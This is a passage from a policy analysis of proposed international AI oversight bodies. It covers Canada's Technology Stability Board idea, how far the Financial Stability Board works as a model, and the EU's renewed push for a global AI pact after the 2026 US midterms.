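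Under Cofone's test, even a private authority could be an improvement, because an outsider could judge OpenAI against a standard that OpenAI did not write alone. But the industry would still be setting its own standard, and three rivals with similar interests might all prefer a lenient limit. Governments could reduce this problem by adopting the authority's test methods and setting the limits themselves.

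### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, an idea that emerged at a G7 lunch with technology executives in June 2026. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a forum where countries could set common standards, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), according to OpenAI's head of global affairs (Hemmadi, 2026). Altman wanted the forum to establish "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of risks. PYMNTS adds that the technology leaders reportedly wanted the United States to lead the coalition and China to stay out.

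Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, had earlier outlined a similarly named "Geotechnology Stability Board", a technocratic body that would assess weaknesses in the global system and coordinate responses to rapid AI-driven change.

Carney governed the Bank of Canada during the 2008 financial crisis and later the Bank of England. In June he saw a "model risk" similar to that of 2008 in dependence on a few AI systems, and called for redundancy and diversity in AI infrastructure (The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). The same concern applies to relying on a single test everywhere.

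By early December 2026, little was known about what the Board would do. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that it would evaluate models before their release, and that he had discussed it with his G7 counterparts and other G20 countries (The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026)). When reporters asked him the next day whether Canada was leading these efforts, he pointed to domestic legislation and to Canada's $150 million investment in the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026)). On 3 December Solomon said the world needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Canada does not appear to have published a charter, a budget or a list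 of members for the Board.

Public support has come mainly from civil society. In November The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders to back the Board (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Governments have been more cautious. In early September all the G20 members, including Canada, supported an American-led approach that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs (TechRepublic, 2026, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*). A board that only advised governments might be compatible with that position, but one that decided which models companies could release would not be.

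### Is the Financial Stability Board a fair model?

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together central banks, finance ministries and other financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international bodies. It coordinates their work and promotes common policies. It can't bind its members, but it can still have a large effect. In 2015 it published a standard under which the world's most important banks would need enough resources to absorb losses equal to at least 16% of their risk-weighted assets, rising later to 18%. The FSB could not fine a bank that fell short, but regulators in the United States, the EU, the UK and elsewhere wrote similar requirements into their own rules and could punish banks that broke them.

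This record answers the objection that a board without binding powers must be useless. But the FSB depends on several things that an AI board would not have at first:

- Its members already supervised banks. Many AI regulators have no comparable powers. In August 2026 the FSB's own chair, Andrew Bailey, warned that many jurisdictions lack effective procedures for managing the release of frontier models (PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*).
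- Specialised committees had spent decades writing detailed banking standards, so the FSB had something to coordinate. AI still lacks agreed tests.
- The United States and China both belong to the FSB. An AI board without the United States would have no member with direct authority over most frontier developers, and the executives' plan to exclude China would also depart from the model.

The board Solomon describes would also differ from the FSB by evaluating models before release. The FSB doesn't approve banks' new products, and national supervisors examine individual banks. The board would need its own laboratory, secure access to unreleased models and far more technical staff. It would look more like an international version of the UK's AI Security Institute.

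The FSB is therefore a fair model for a board that coordinates national testers, reviews how each country regulates AI and publishes the results, but a poor one for an international inspector. Canada could start with coordination, since the government institutes can already do the testing.

The FSB has also begun to work on AI, but mostly on how banks and other financial firms use it. RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* describes a consultation on 12 "sound practices" for those firms, which the FSB presents as good practice and not as a new standard. Bailey called on jurisdictions to prioritise support for safe and responsible model releases, and the FSB (2026) was considering what it could do within its mandate.

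### The EU's renewed push

The EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the November 2026 American midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, European officials hope that a weaker President Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make a deal easier. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw working with Congress as a chance to discuss global AI governance, but thought it would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She argued that AI incidents often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

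The election probably helps less than the EU hopes. The new Congress can hold hearings, fund government testers and pass bills, but Trump can veto those bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The president also conducts foreign policy, and a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A binding pact that includes the United States therefore seems unlikely before the next president takes office in January 2029, unless Trump changes his mind.

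A smaller agreement is more realistic. Congress could pay for American testers to compare methods with testers in Europe, Japan and Canada, and include the money in a spending bill that the president wants to sign. The EU can also act alone. The open letter to EU leaders asks them to build the capacity to verify what developers report, including their use of computing power and test results. If European testers shared their methods for doing this, other countries could use them without signing a pact.
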